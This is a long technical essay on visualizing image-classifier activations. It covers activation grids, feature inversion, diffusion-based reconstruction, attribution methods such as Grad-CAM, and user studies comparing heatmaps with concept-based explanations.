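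For example, take two unrelated channels with typical activations of 10 and 2 (measured as the root mean square), and a target of (30, 8). Raising the first channel by its typical activation adds 10 × 30 = 300 to the plain dot product, and raising the second by its own adds 2 × 8 = 16. Whitening divides the target by the mean squares, 100 and 4, which gives (0.3, 2). The same increases now add 3 and 4. The second channel now counts for more because an activation of 8 is more unusual for it than 30 is for the first.

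Whitening also keeps channels that always rise and fall together from being counted several times. The pictures may be better because channels that are strongly active in almost every photograph no longer dominate the optimization. The drawback, as with ranking a dictionary by relative activation, is that a channel that is rarely active can get a very large weight.

The code's version of the cosine factor may have no effect. It averages over the layer's 512 channels instead of summing them, does not divide by the target's length, and replaces any value below 0.1 with 0.1. Before that replacement, the factor can't exceed the target's length divided by 512, so if the whitened target is shorter than about 51, the factor is always 0.1 and the objective is an ordinary dot product again. Whitening can shorten a target a lot, as it did in the example, so it is worth checking the target's length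 before reusing the code.

Another choice is where in the synthetic image to measure *h*. The atlas code measures it at the central position, and Lucent also has an objective for a single position. The notebook for activation grids averages the match over all positions, which form a 3 by 3 block at mixed4d for an image 48 pixels wide. The notebook uses the dot product without the cosine factor or whitening.

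Averaging suits textures better than objects, because fur can fill an image but an eye needs something else around it. Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, found a similar problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. They copied one activation vector to every position of a hidden layer and let the network generate the picture. Vectors for fur produced a continuous coat, but a vector for an eye produced a single long, stretched eye. Repeating the eye vector in separate blocks, two or three positions wide, produced recognizable eyes. The central position seems the better choice for object parts.

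### The notebook's simple version

*Activation Grids* begins with a simple version meant for teaching. The code creates a noise image of 48 by 48 pixels for each of the 196 activation vectors, adds the 196 dot products into one objective and runs 1,024 optimization steps. No image affects another image's dot product, so these are effectively 196 separate optimizations running side by side. The code then trims two pixels from every edge of each image and tiles the results into a mosaic 616 pixels wide.

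One of the two faults the notebook describes is that cells may differ in distracting ways. An activation vector in a high layer can fit many different images, so one cell may show a dog's snout facing left while the next shows a snout facing right. The viewer may think the layer detected different things, but the difference comes only from the random starting noise. Another Lucid notebook shows the same effect in five pictures of a single channel.

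The other fault is memory use. To compute the gradient, the code has to keep the network's intermediate results for all 196 images at once. At mixed3a, it would need them for 784 images.

### Shared image components

The better version reduces the disagreement by building similar cells partly from shared components. It first applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the table of activations with a few additive groups. With six groups, each position gets six weights, one for how strongly each group is present there. The code rescales the weights so that each group's highest weight is 1.

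The optimizer then works on six shared images, *s*₁ to *s*₆, and one unique image *u*ᵢ for each of the 196 cells. The picture in cell *i* is

*x*ᵢ = 0.7 *u*ᵢ + 0.5 (*g*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *g*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + … + *g*ᵢ₆*s*₆)

where *g*ᵢⱼ is the cell's weight for group *j*. The code does this addition before it converts the result into ordinary colors.

Suppose the first group covers the puppy's face. A cell with a weight of 1 for this group and 0 for the others receives half of *s*₁. Its neighbor, with weights of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, receives 0.4 of *s*₁ and 0.1 of *s*₂. If a left-facing snout starts to form in *s*₁, it also starts to form in both cells, where completing it is easier than building one that faces right.

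Sharing can strongly affect optimization. If 20 cells all have a weight of 1 for a group and their gradients point the same way, a plain gradient step changes each cell about ten times as much through the shared image as through its unique image. Adam, Lucid's default optimizer, reduces this ratio. Where the cells' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the shared image, and the differences between cells have to appear in their unique images.

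To save memory, the code draws 64 cells at random for each step, however large the grid is, and runs only those through the network. Each cell therefore gets fewer updates than in the simple version, which updates every cell 1,024 times over 1,024 steps. In the same number of steps, the code draws each of the 196 cells about 334 times on average. With the 784 cells of mixed3a, the average would be only 84, so a larger grid needs more steps.

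Sharing makes the grid much easier to read as a whole, and makes differences between cells less likely to be accidents of the starting noise. It also leaves the objective unchanged. Each cell still has a complete image of its own, so in principle it could turn into anything, according to the notebook's comments. A penalty on differences between neighbors could also align them, but the optimizer would no longer look only for the best match to each vector.

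However, the sharing also makes cells look more alike than separate optimization would. This affects neighbors most, because their receptive fields overlap and their activation vectors tend to be similar. In an extreme case from Lucid's notebook on aligning pictures, six images with different targets but no unique components all came out the same. The grid's unique components prevent this, but some of the smoothness from cell to cell still comes from the method.

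A continuous coat of fur across ten cells can therefore make the layer's responses at those positions look more similar than they are. Comparing the activation vectors directly, for example by their cosine similarity, is better because it does not depend on the pictures. A second grid made without shared components would also show which resemblances remain.

### Why every cell looks equally vivid

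The pictures show the direction of each activation vector but not its length. If the vectors at two positions point the same way but one is ten times as long, every possible image scores ten times as high for the longer one, so the same image scores best for both. The cosine factor doesn't change this, since it doesn't depend on length.

A patch of plain wall can therefore get a picture as vivid as the one for the puppy's eye. A semantic dictionary's bars would show that the wall's response is weak, but the notebook's grid doesn't, because all its cells are the same size.

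*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* solves this by making the area of each cell proportional to the length of its activation vector. For vectors of length 400 and 100, the first cell has four times the area of the second and is twice as wide. If width were proportional to length instead, the first cell would have 16 times the area, which would exaggerate the difference.

A vector's length is a crude summary of the response. One channel with an activation of 300 gives a vector of length 300, and so do 100 channels with activations of 30 each. A single strong detection and many weak ones would therefore produce cells of the same size.

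### From edges to whole objects

Each grid shows one layer, so following how the network processes a photograph requires several grids. At mixed3a, the cells mostly show edges and small patches of texture. Together they preserve the photograph's layout in some detail, but no single cell reveals much about what the photograph shows. By mixed4d, the cells contain object parts such as snouts and ears.

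*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses pictures of activation vectors averaged over many photographs to describe how the content changes between layers. In mixed4c, the pictures show things that many classes have in common, such as eyes, leaves and water. The pictures in mixed5b correspond more closely to the output classes. For example, sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but appear together in one picture in mixed5b.

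The late layers need more careful reading because a cell's picture can show much more than its share of the photograph. Receptive fields grow with depth, so several neighboring positions in mixed5b may respond to the same dog. The grid could then show several dog heads where the photograph has one. A feature's place within a cell also doesn't show where it is in the photograph. An ear in the upper left corner of a cell means that the cell's activation vector favors ears, but the ear may be anywhere within the receptive field.

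### Matching the vector instead of maximizing

An older method, feature inversion, looks for an image that reproduces the activations instead of one that activates the same channels as strongly as possible. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, minimize

|*h* − *v*|² / |*v*|² + λ*R*(*x*)

where *R*(*x*) penalizes unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the objectives on the example with *v* = (3, 4), leaving out the penalty and the division by |*v*|².

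| Image's activations *h* | Dot product (higher is better) | With cosine factor, *n* = 1 (higher is better) | Squared distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 40 | 32 | 45 |
| (4.2, 5.6) | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Each objective favors a different image. Only inversion favors one that activates the channels exactly as much as the photograph did, so it should produce a fainter picture where the response is weak. That would partly solve the problem of equally vivid cells, but a faint picture of an ear is harder to recognize than an exaggerated one.

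*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses this objective in atlases of vision transformers that classify microscope images of tissue. For each atlas cell, the code minimizes the squared distance to a target vector over 8,192 iterations. The same procedure could work for the cells of an activation grid.

Mahendran and Vedaldi mostly inverted all of a layer's activations together, which shows how much information about the photograph remains in the layer, but not which detectors responded where. They could reconstruct a recognizable photograph from every convolutional layer of a network similar to AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, though the reconstructions became blurrier in deeper layers.

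They also inverted only the central 5 by 5 positions of each layer, which is closer to an activation grid. The penalty removed image content that did not affect those positions. In some layers, the remaining content covered a noticeably smaller area than the theoretical receptive field, so a grid cell may depend on only part of that field.

An image can match the activations more closely and still be harder to interpret. For the network's last layer, the average inversion error was 5.3 percent with a weak penalty and 8.5 percent with one a hundred times stronger. The researchers chose the stronger penalty because it produced images that were easier to interpret. With a much weaker one, the activations matched very well but the image barely resembled anything natural. The penalty determines part of what the viewer sees, even though the method uses no other images as a guide.

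A good reconstruction also does not require accurate activations. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the activations of 64 photographs and then reconstructed the images from the noisy activations. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, another convolutional classifier, they recovered the photographs accurately even when the correlation between the noisy and original activations was only 0.3. Two very different sets of activations can therefore lead to nearly the same picture, at least when the difference is random noise.

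### Learned image priors

Other methods train a second network to turn activations back into images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, used this approach to recover colors and rough outlines from high layers and even from the class probabilities. Once trained, such a network doesn't need a separate optimization for each photograph.

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) applies the idea to an image encoder from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It uses reconstruction quality as a measure of how much information the encoder keeps. This is reasonable for comparing encoders, but the second network has learned from its training images what photographs usually look like, so it can fill gaps in the activations with likely content.

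The source of a detail is especially hard to trace when training rewards realism. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) explains that, under one kind of training objective, any natural-looking image is acceptable if it roughly fits a blurry prediction. The activations might determine only that the image shows a brown animal with a dark nose, and the second network would supply the individual hairs.

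Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are even stronger priors. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) starts with MiniSD, a pretrained diffusion model that produces 256-by-256-pixel images. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains an additional network to steer it with the activations of a classifier's last layer before pooling, the step that averages over positions. For the classifier ResNet50, these activations form a 7-by-7 grid of vectors with 2,048 numbers each. FeatInv keeps their spatial arrangement but produces one image for the whole layer rather than one per position.

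The researchers reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three classifiers. They ran each reconstruction through the same classifier and checked whether the top class for the original photograph was among the top five for the reconstruction. They also measured the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of the photograph and its reconstruction. The last column of the table comes from a baseline in which MiniSD received a text prompt with the name of a class but no activations.

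| Classifier | Median cosine similarity | Class in top five, from all positions | Class in top five, from pooled activations | Class in top five, from class name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 87% | 47% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% | 47% | 93% |

The high class matches are less impressive than they look, because for ResNet50 a prompt with the class name did slightly better than the full set of activations. The comparison isn't exact, since the correct answer is the class in the prompt for the baseline but the classifier's own prediction for the other tests. Still, it shows that a picture can pass this test without depicting anything the layer detected besides the class.

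A test with swapped classifiers supports the same conclusion. ResNet50 ranked the expected class in its top five for 94 percent of the pictures made from SwinV2's activations, but for only 87 percent of those made from its own. A picture that several classifiers recognize is probably a good example of its class, but that doesn't make it a faithful picture of one classifier's activations.

Cosine similarity is the more relevant measure. Neukirch and colleagues consider the alignment very good for the two newer classifiers, which seems generous. A similarity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 52 degrees, so only 37 percent of the new vector's squared length lies along the original's direction. For ResNet50, the share is 16 percent. The same check would work for an activation grid. One could run each finished cell back through the network and print its cosine similarity to the target beside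 the picture.

### What a strong prior adds

FeatInv always gives the diffusion model the same text prompt, which asks for a high-quality, detailed and professional image, so a sharp result is not evidence that the layer contained sharp detail. With pooled activations, the pictures still had a realism score close to that of ordinary MiniSD output, although fewer than half matched the original class. FeatInv also had to raise the influence of the text prompt from 1.75 to 8 to get natural-looking pictures, because the prior has to add more when the activations determine less.

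This would be a problem for an activation grid made with a diffusion model, because a vector from a single position, like a pooled vector, has no spatial arrangement to constrain the picture. So the model might turn a vector for a furry ear into a complete, convincing dog.

The prior can also make unusual images look more like familiar ones. When Neukirch and colleagues tried FeatInv on artworks, which differ in style from its training photographs, the reconstructions kept the content fairly well but changed the style more than they did for ordinary photographs. If a classifier had learned something odd about brushstrokes, a prior trained on photographs might replace it with something normal.

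Researchers who reconstruct images, for example from medical scans, call such additions hallucinated content. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines this as meaningful-looking content that the procedure introduces or greatly amplifies without justification from the measurement. Some of it looks plausible by itself and can be detected only by comparison with the true image.

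For activations, even that comparison is not enough. If a picture generated from a photograph of a cat contains a dog's nose, the prior may have added it, or the layer may have responded to the cat as it would to a dog. One way to find out is to edit out the nose and run the picture through the network again. If the activation vector hardly changes, or moves closer to the target, the nose probably came from the prior.

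FeatInv's method for displaying concepts avoids part of the problem by comparing pictures. The code generates one image from the original activations, then reduces one component of them to 25 percent of its strength and generates a second image from the same random noise. It does this for five noise samples and takes the median difference at each pixel. Content that the prior adds to both images tends to cancel out, so the differences are better evidence than either image alone. However, each new classifier or layer requires training a separate model, which took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs.

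Later work by Shu (2026), *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, tries to do without an image prior. It argues that many images can match the same activations, so the starting noise and the prior decide which one a search returns. Shu's method works backward through the network from the chosen activations, using the network's behavior on the original photograph. At each stage it applies a linear correction fitted in advance on sample images. One set of corrections for a vision transformer gives a separate picture for each of its 49 image patches, much like an activation grid, without running an optimization for each one. If the chosen activations are all zero, the picture is blank, so weak responses don't have to look vivid.

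But these pictures depend on the photograph as well as the activation vector. When Shu kept the vector and substituted another photograph's internal state, the picture changed to suit the new photograph. This is useful for studying how a particular photograph produced its activations. Optimization with weak regularizers is still better for showing what the vector represents in general, though the result looks less natural.

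## What the displays show that a pixel heatmap cannot

For the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, pixel heatmaps would probably highlight the puppy's head for "Labrador retriever" and the kitten's head for "tiger cat". An activation grid shows what the layer detected at both heads, but it also includes a picture for every patch of background, whether or not that patch affected the score for either class.

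Location is often not enough to explain a classification. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that the classifier ResNet50 labeled "shovel". A heatmap can show which parts of the photograph led to this mistake, but not why they counted as evidence for a shovel. The paper's method combines channels into groups and illustrates each group with crops from photographs. The two most influential groups seemed to respond to dirt and to ski pants. Both often appear in photographs of shovels, the ski pants because people wear them to clear snow.

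*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares three portraits that a network placed in different age groups. The heatmaps highlight the eyes in all three, but example images for the relevant channels suggest that the network responded to large irises in the youngest face, more of the white of the eye in the middle one, and heavy wrinkles in the oldest.

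A display of activations, by contrast, includes detections that did little for the output. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, measured how common this is just before a network's final classification step. For each image, they added the features' contributions, largest first, until the sum gave the same class as the full network. One feature of a vision transformer was active in 78.1 percent of the images of one class, but they needed it to reproduce the prediction in only 10.0 percent. An omitted feature may still have contributed, because the procedure stops as soon as the original class leads. Even so, activity alone is weak evidence that the network relied on a feature.

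### Two complaints about pixel heatmaps

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes two criticisms of pixel heatmaps. The first is that pixels are poor units. The same dark pixel could belong to a nose, a shadow or a tire, depending on the pixels around it. Brightening a photograph of a puppy changes nearly every pixel value but not what the photograph shows. A single pixel is also very far from a concept like "Labrador retriever".

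The second complaint is that a heatmap shows only one class at a time and gives the viewer no way to examine a point more closely.

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a good test of both complaints, because it makes a heatmap from hidden activations. It works on networks that average each channel over all positions and then compute the logits as weighted sums of the averages. InceptionV1 does this after mixed5b. If *w*ₖ is the weight of channel *k* for a class, the class's map is

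*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *a*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

The class's logit equals the average of *M* over the layer's 49 positions, plus a constant, so the map divides the logit among the positions without approximation.

Most of the first complaint doesn't apply to CAM, because it works with the activation vector at each position rather than with individual pixels. But it then enlarges the 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph and lays it on top, so each number covers 32 by 32 pixels. The viewer sees a glow over the puppy's head and again has to guess what the layer detected there. Olah and colleagues object that CAM uses the hidden layer to calculate the result but not to explain it.

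The second complaint is weaker because it applies to the usual display rather than to the methods themselves. CAM can make a map for any of the 1,000 classes from the same activations by changing the weights, and a pixel method can repeat its calculation for each class. Olah and colleagues instead compute how much each position contributes to each of the 1,000 classes, compress these numbers into a single overlay and lay it over an activation grid. When the viewer points at a cell, a legend lists the classes that the position supports most. An ordinary heatmap could include the same kind of legend.

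Researchers still debate which units a heatmap should be built from. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) build heatmaps from named concepts such as "yellow beak". They test the maps by revealing a photograph's pixels in order of supposed importance and measuring how the class score responds. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1, compared with 58.0 for the best pixel-based method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM, a popular generalization of CAM. The improvement in locating the evidence is small, so the main benefit of larger units is probably that people can understand them.

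Elisha and colleagues also criticize feature visualization as too abstract and hard to connect to human concepts. This is a fair criticism of both displays, since the viewer still has to interpret the pictures.

### Adding attribution

The bars in a dictionary and the cell sizes in a grid measure only how strong a response was, not whether it affected the prediction. A large bar can belong to a channel that supports the predicted class, counts against it, or has no effect on it.

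Achtibat and colleagues found an example in VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, where four channels respond to buttons or keys. Their activations look partly alike on photographs of remote controls and laptops, so a semantic dictionary could easily list them side by side. But the channels affect the classification differently. The two for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop computer", while one for keyboard layouts supported "laptop computer" and counted against "remote control". The fourth had little effect on either class and mattered mainly for "typewriter keyboard".

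Attribution, one of the options for ranking a dictionary's channels, supplies this missing information. For channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) and a class with logit *L*, the 2018 article uses

*A*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = *a*ₖ(*x*, *y*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Multiplying the activation by the gradient of the logit gives an estimate of how much the logit would fall if the activation dropped to zero.

The table shows invented values for one position in the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, with three active channels and two classes.

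| Channel | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Attribution, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Attribution, tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | −0.01 | −2 |
| Snout | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Whiskers | 50 | −0.04 | −2 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Total | | | 3 | | 1.5 |

A heatmap of this layer for "Labrador retriever" would show only the total of 3 at this position. A single channel with an attribution of 3 would give the same total, so the heatmap doesn't show that the whiskers count against the class. A second heatmap for "tiger cat" would show 1.5. From the two heatmaps, a viewer could tell that this position supports both classes, but not that the ear supports one and the whiskers the other.

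A semantic dictionary that ranks channels by activation would put the whiskers last, although they have the largest attribution for "tiger cat".

Summing attributions over positions instead of channels gives one number per channel for the whole photograph. This also hides opposing effects. If the ear channel contributes 4 at one position and −3 at another, its total is 1. Displaying every channel at every position would avoid both kinds of loss, but it would require 103,488 numbers for each class at mixed4d, so the 2018 article also groups them.

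Grad-CAM loses a little more information than this kind of positional total. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that Grad-CAM first averages each channel's gradient over all positions. Suppose the whisker gradient for "Labrador retriever" is −0.04 at this position but averages −0.01 across the layer, while the other two gradients are the same everywhere. Grad-CAM would then give the position 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5 instead of 3. At mixed5b, the averaging makes no difference because the gradient is the same at every position. Grad-CAM also replaces negative totals with zero, so positions that count against a class look the same as those with no effect.

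### Labrador retriever against tiger cat

The figure at the top of the 2018 article compares two possible labels for one photograph, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". It uses attribution to select the channels in mixed4d that matter for the two classes, and shows each as a feature visualization, as in a semantic dictionary. When the viewer points at a channel, a heatmap shows where in the photograph it was active. The blog post of the same title, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, has a version of the figure that includes scores for the net evidence for each class.

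In the combined display, the picture shows what a channel responds to, the heatmap shows where it responded, and the attribution estimates how much that mattered. The heatmap shows one channel's activations, not the importance of pixels for a class. A viewer can see that the floppy ear channel was active on the puppy's ears and raised the score for "Labrador retriever", and could notice if it had been active on the kitten's ears instead.

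Comparing classes is at least as useful as looking at the pictures. In the table above, the attributions for "Labrador retriever" minus those for "tiger cat" are 6 for the ear, 0.5 for the snout and −5 for the whiskers. These differences add up to a net advantage of 1.5 for the dog, because the ear and the whiskers almost cancel. The snout barely affects the choice because it supports both classes almost equally.

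*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* contains an example of such shared evidence. In layer mixed4d, pictures of windows had strong attribution to "fireboat" but even stronger attribution to "streetcar". Someone looking only at the evidence for "fireboat" would consider the windows important, although they are a poor way to tell the two classes apart. Water and buildings separate them much better.

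*Show and Tell* (2025) has a similar display for photographs that fit two labels. It lists the concepts that contributed most to each label, with a heatmap for the top one. Its network is a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates how strongly named concepts are present and then predicts the class from those estimates. The names make the display easier to read than synthetic pictures, but it requires a concept bottleneck model, while the 2018 interface works on a network that wasn't designed to be explained.

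### Doubts about attribution

The example treats the logit as a simple sum, but several nonlinear steps separate mixed4d from the output. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many attribution methods seem unreliable. They also raise the more basic worry that an output may depend on interactions between activations, with no single correct way to divide credit among them.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, shows the difficulty. Suppose two neighboring positions have ear activations of 200 and 190, and the pooled value raises the logit by 0.02 per unit. The ordinary gradient assigns an attribution of 4 to the first position and 0 to the second. But removing the first activation alone would lower the pooled value from 200 to 190 and the logit by 0.2.

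The order of removal matters too. If we remove the 200 first and then the 190, the logit falls by 0.2 and then by 3.8. In the opposite order, it falls by 0 and then by 4. The total is 4 either way, but each activation's share depends on the order, an effect called path dependence.

The 2018 article changes how the gradient passes through max pooling when computing attributions to positions. It divides the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations instead of giving all of it to the largest. This removes checkerboard patterns that would otherwise dominate the display. In the example, the attributions become about 2.1 and 1.9. This seems a fairer split between two nearly equal detections, although neither number is the effect of removing that detection alone.

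In reply to the worry about path dependence, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argues that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded, because the calculation from one to the next is essentially linear. For layers further apart, the paper reports from experience that attribution from the output to high-level features has been much more consistent than attribution to the input. It also suggests that interfaces could show how much an attribution depends on the path.

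Only the second reply covers the Labrador comparison, since mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b all lie between mixed4d and the logits. That reply is plausible, but the article supports it with experience rather than measurements. Fel and colleagues similarly argue for late layers in *CRAFT*, because gradient-based scores become noisier the farther a layer is from the output. Attribution at mixed4d should therefore be more reliable than attribution to pixels, but less reliable than at mixed5b, where the relationship to the logits is exactly linear.

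In the activation atlases, average attributions in the early layers were very small and the top classes fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence of the class. A legend of classes under a grid for mixed3a, an early layer, would therefore be mostly noise.

A more direct check is to remove a detection and run the rest of the network again. Achtibat and colleagues did this after finding that VGG-16 used a watermark to recognize a photograph of a safe. They set the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark's area to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The channels helped but were not decisive, so the network must also have used other evidence. The attribution scores alone would not have shown this. A viewer could easily do the same for the few entries in a semantic dictionary.

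### Predicting the effect of a pasted object

If the pictures and attributions are informative, people should be able to use them to predict how a change to a photograph will affect its classification. "Activation Atlas" (2019) tested this by arranging pictures of averaged activation vectors by how much more each vector supported one class than another, and looking for pictures that seemed out of place.

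In the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one detector's picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The researchers predicted that adding a baseball would make the network more likely to classify a whale as a shark, and pasted one into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

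In another comparison, a round, metallic shape supported "scuba diver" over "snorkel" and also had strong attribution to "steam locomotive". The network apparently used its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. Noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan", but pasting them into a photograph of a frying pan had less effect. This fits the attribution plot, where the noodle pictures were closer to the middle and so distinguished the two classes less.

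To go beyond single examples, the researchers tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the predicted class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the most effective corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, since any patch may cover evidence for the original class.

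The first figure is the better measure of the researchers' understanding, because trying several corners and sizes gives each patch more chances to succeed. For a fair comparison, a noise patch would need the same chances. Even 2 in 5 is impressive when a patch has to change the classification to one particular class out of 1,000, although the two classes were often already similar.

The article reports that some comparisons suggested no useful patches and that some pictures had no effect when pasted in. The ten patches are therefore not a random sample of readings, and their success rate does not measure how often a viewer will interpret a picture correctly. The article also notes that the researchers tested only InceptionV1 and that specially optimized adversarial patches are far more effective.

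The experiment supports the claim that people can learn something true about a network from pictures of whole activation vectors, which activation grids also use. The atlas pictures are made in much the same way as those in a grid, but each atlas vector is an average of similar activations from many photographs, which probably removes oddities that a single photograph would retain. The atlas also let the researchers search a million activations for something surprising.

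A grid of the whale photograph could not have suggested the baseball, because the photograph contained nothing like it. A grid of a shark photograph might have suggested it, if the cell over the mouth showed something like red stitching. A pixel heatmap could only have highlighted the mouth. The support for semantic dictionaries is even weaker, because the researchers read pictures of combined channels, not separate ones.

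*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a similar test that requires no human interpretation, which makes it easier to repeat on many classes. The test takes the image examples that would explain a class to a user, combines them into one image and checks whether the network assigns that image to the class. It measures whether the examples contain the right evidence, but not whether a person would recognize that evidence.

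### User studies of "where" and "what"

Several user studies have compared heatmaps with explanations that also show what the network detected. None of the studies below included a semantic dictionary or an activation grid, so they test the general idea rather than these displays.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence about heatmaps. Its 1,150 participants studied images alongside a network's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers on new images without heatmaps. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of participants who had seen no heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

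In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and Grad-CAM raised the score to 1.34. Grad-CAM scored 1.10 in a leaf classification task, but only 0.90 in a task about a network's mistakes on ImageNet, where none of the six heatmap methods scored above 1. Heatmaps seem to help when the answer is a location, such as the snow behind a husky, and to help less when the viewer knows where to look but not what the network detected there.

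A bad explanation can also be worse than none. Colin and colleagues gave one group maps that marked visually striking areas without using the network at all. That group scored 0.95 on the huskies and wolves and 0.94 on ImageNet, but 1.02 on the leaves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) draws the same conclusion from these experiments.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, against four kinds of heatmap, with 25 people for each. Their method shows a separate heatmap for each important channel and example images for that channel. Participants saw photographs with a thick black border and had to decide whether the border had influenced the network. The researchers had trained one network that used the border and one that did not.

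| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns, so the people who saw Integrated Gradients, a method that scores individual pixels, were close to chance. They were also the most confident. Participants rated Concept Relevance Propagation the least clear explanation, although it led to the best answers. Confidence and perceived clarity are evidently poor ways to judge such displays.

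The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of showing what a channel detects. Concept Relevance Propagation also gave participants several heatmaps instead of one, and the separate maps may have made the border easier to notice. The question was mostly about a location, and the examples were crops of real photographs, which people may find easier to interpret than synthetic pictures.

More recent results are mixed. CRAFT did well in two of three tasks when its developers tested it with the method of Colin and colleagues. But when Geng and colleagues later ran a similar test with 465 participants, CRAFT did not help. Their own method, VisionLogic, marks regions of a photograph where blurring switches off a relevant feature. A score of 1 again means that participants did no better than they would with no explanation.

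| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (control) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

ACE, which also explains a class with recurring visual concepts, was practically no better than no explanation, so showing what a network detected is evidently not enough by itself. VisionLogic's regions passed a test of whether they affected the feature, which may explain its advantage. But VisionLogic's developers ran this study, and CRAFT and Concept Relevance Propagation also did best in studies run by their own developers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

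Elisha and colleagues (2026) had 58 people match a highlighted concept to one of five explanations. Participants chose correctly 72 percent of the time with ConEx and 58 percent with ACE, but the study had no group that saw ordinary heatmaps. In the survey for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from a heatmap and a partly masked photograph. This measures whether viewers can recognize the highlighted area, not whether they know what the network detected in it.

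In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) compared heatmaps with pictures that have recognizable content. They used simple line drawings to explain a network's judgments of facial expressions. The 19 people they interviewed generally found heatmaps unhelpful when they could not see the photograph underneath. A second study showed 176 people each image for a fraction of a second. With more time, they got better at recognizing the predicted expression from every kind of image except the bare heatmap.

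This comparison favors the drawings, because people normally see a heatmap on top of the photograph. The method also adjusts each drawing to match the predicted expression, so a drawing can communicate the prediction well without accurately reflecting the hidden layers. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) goes further by using mock-up explanations of bird classifications. In its concept version, pointing at a concept marks its location with a dot, much as the 2018 interface shows where a channel was active. Mock-ups let researchers control exactly what participants see, but no network produced these explanations, so the results can only concern how they are presented.

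## Cutting the display down to a readable size

A semantic dictionary of mixed4d shows only 784 of the layer's 103,488 activations, but that is still a lot to read. Dictionaries for the nine layers from mixed3a to mixed5b would have 10,584 entries in total. Many entries repeat, because one floppy ear channel can rank in the top four at a dozen neighboring positions, but a viewer has to visit those positions to see the repetition.

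*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough measure of reading time. Participants looked at a photograph and marked whether each concept on a list, such as "bed" or "sofa", was present. With 32 concepts, the median time was 46.2 seconds per photograph, or about 1.4 seconds per concept. At that speed, reading 784 entries would take about 19 minutes, and reading all 103,488 activations would take more than 41 hours. Feature visualizations are probably slower to read than words.

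### How many items a viewer can use

The same study measured how well people used lists of different lengths. Its 125 participants saw explanations of four classes, each a weighted sum of concepts, and guessed which class the network had predicted. One group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognized | Correct guesses |
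|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

People took almost three times as long with a list of 32 concepts as with a list of 8, and their guesses were no better. When participants chose the length themselves, knowing how often each explanation agreed with the network, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but their results seem to support a limit of about 8.
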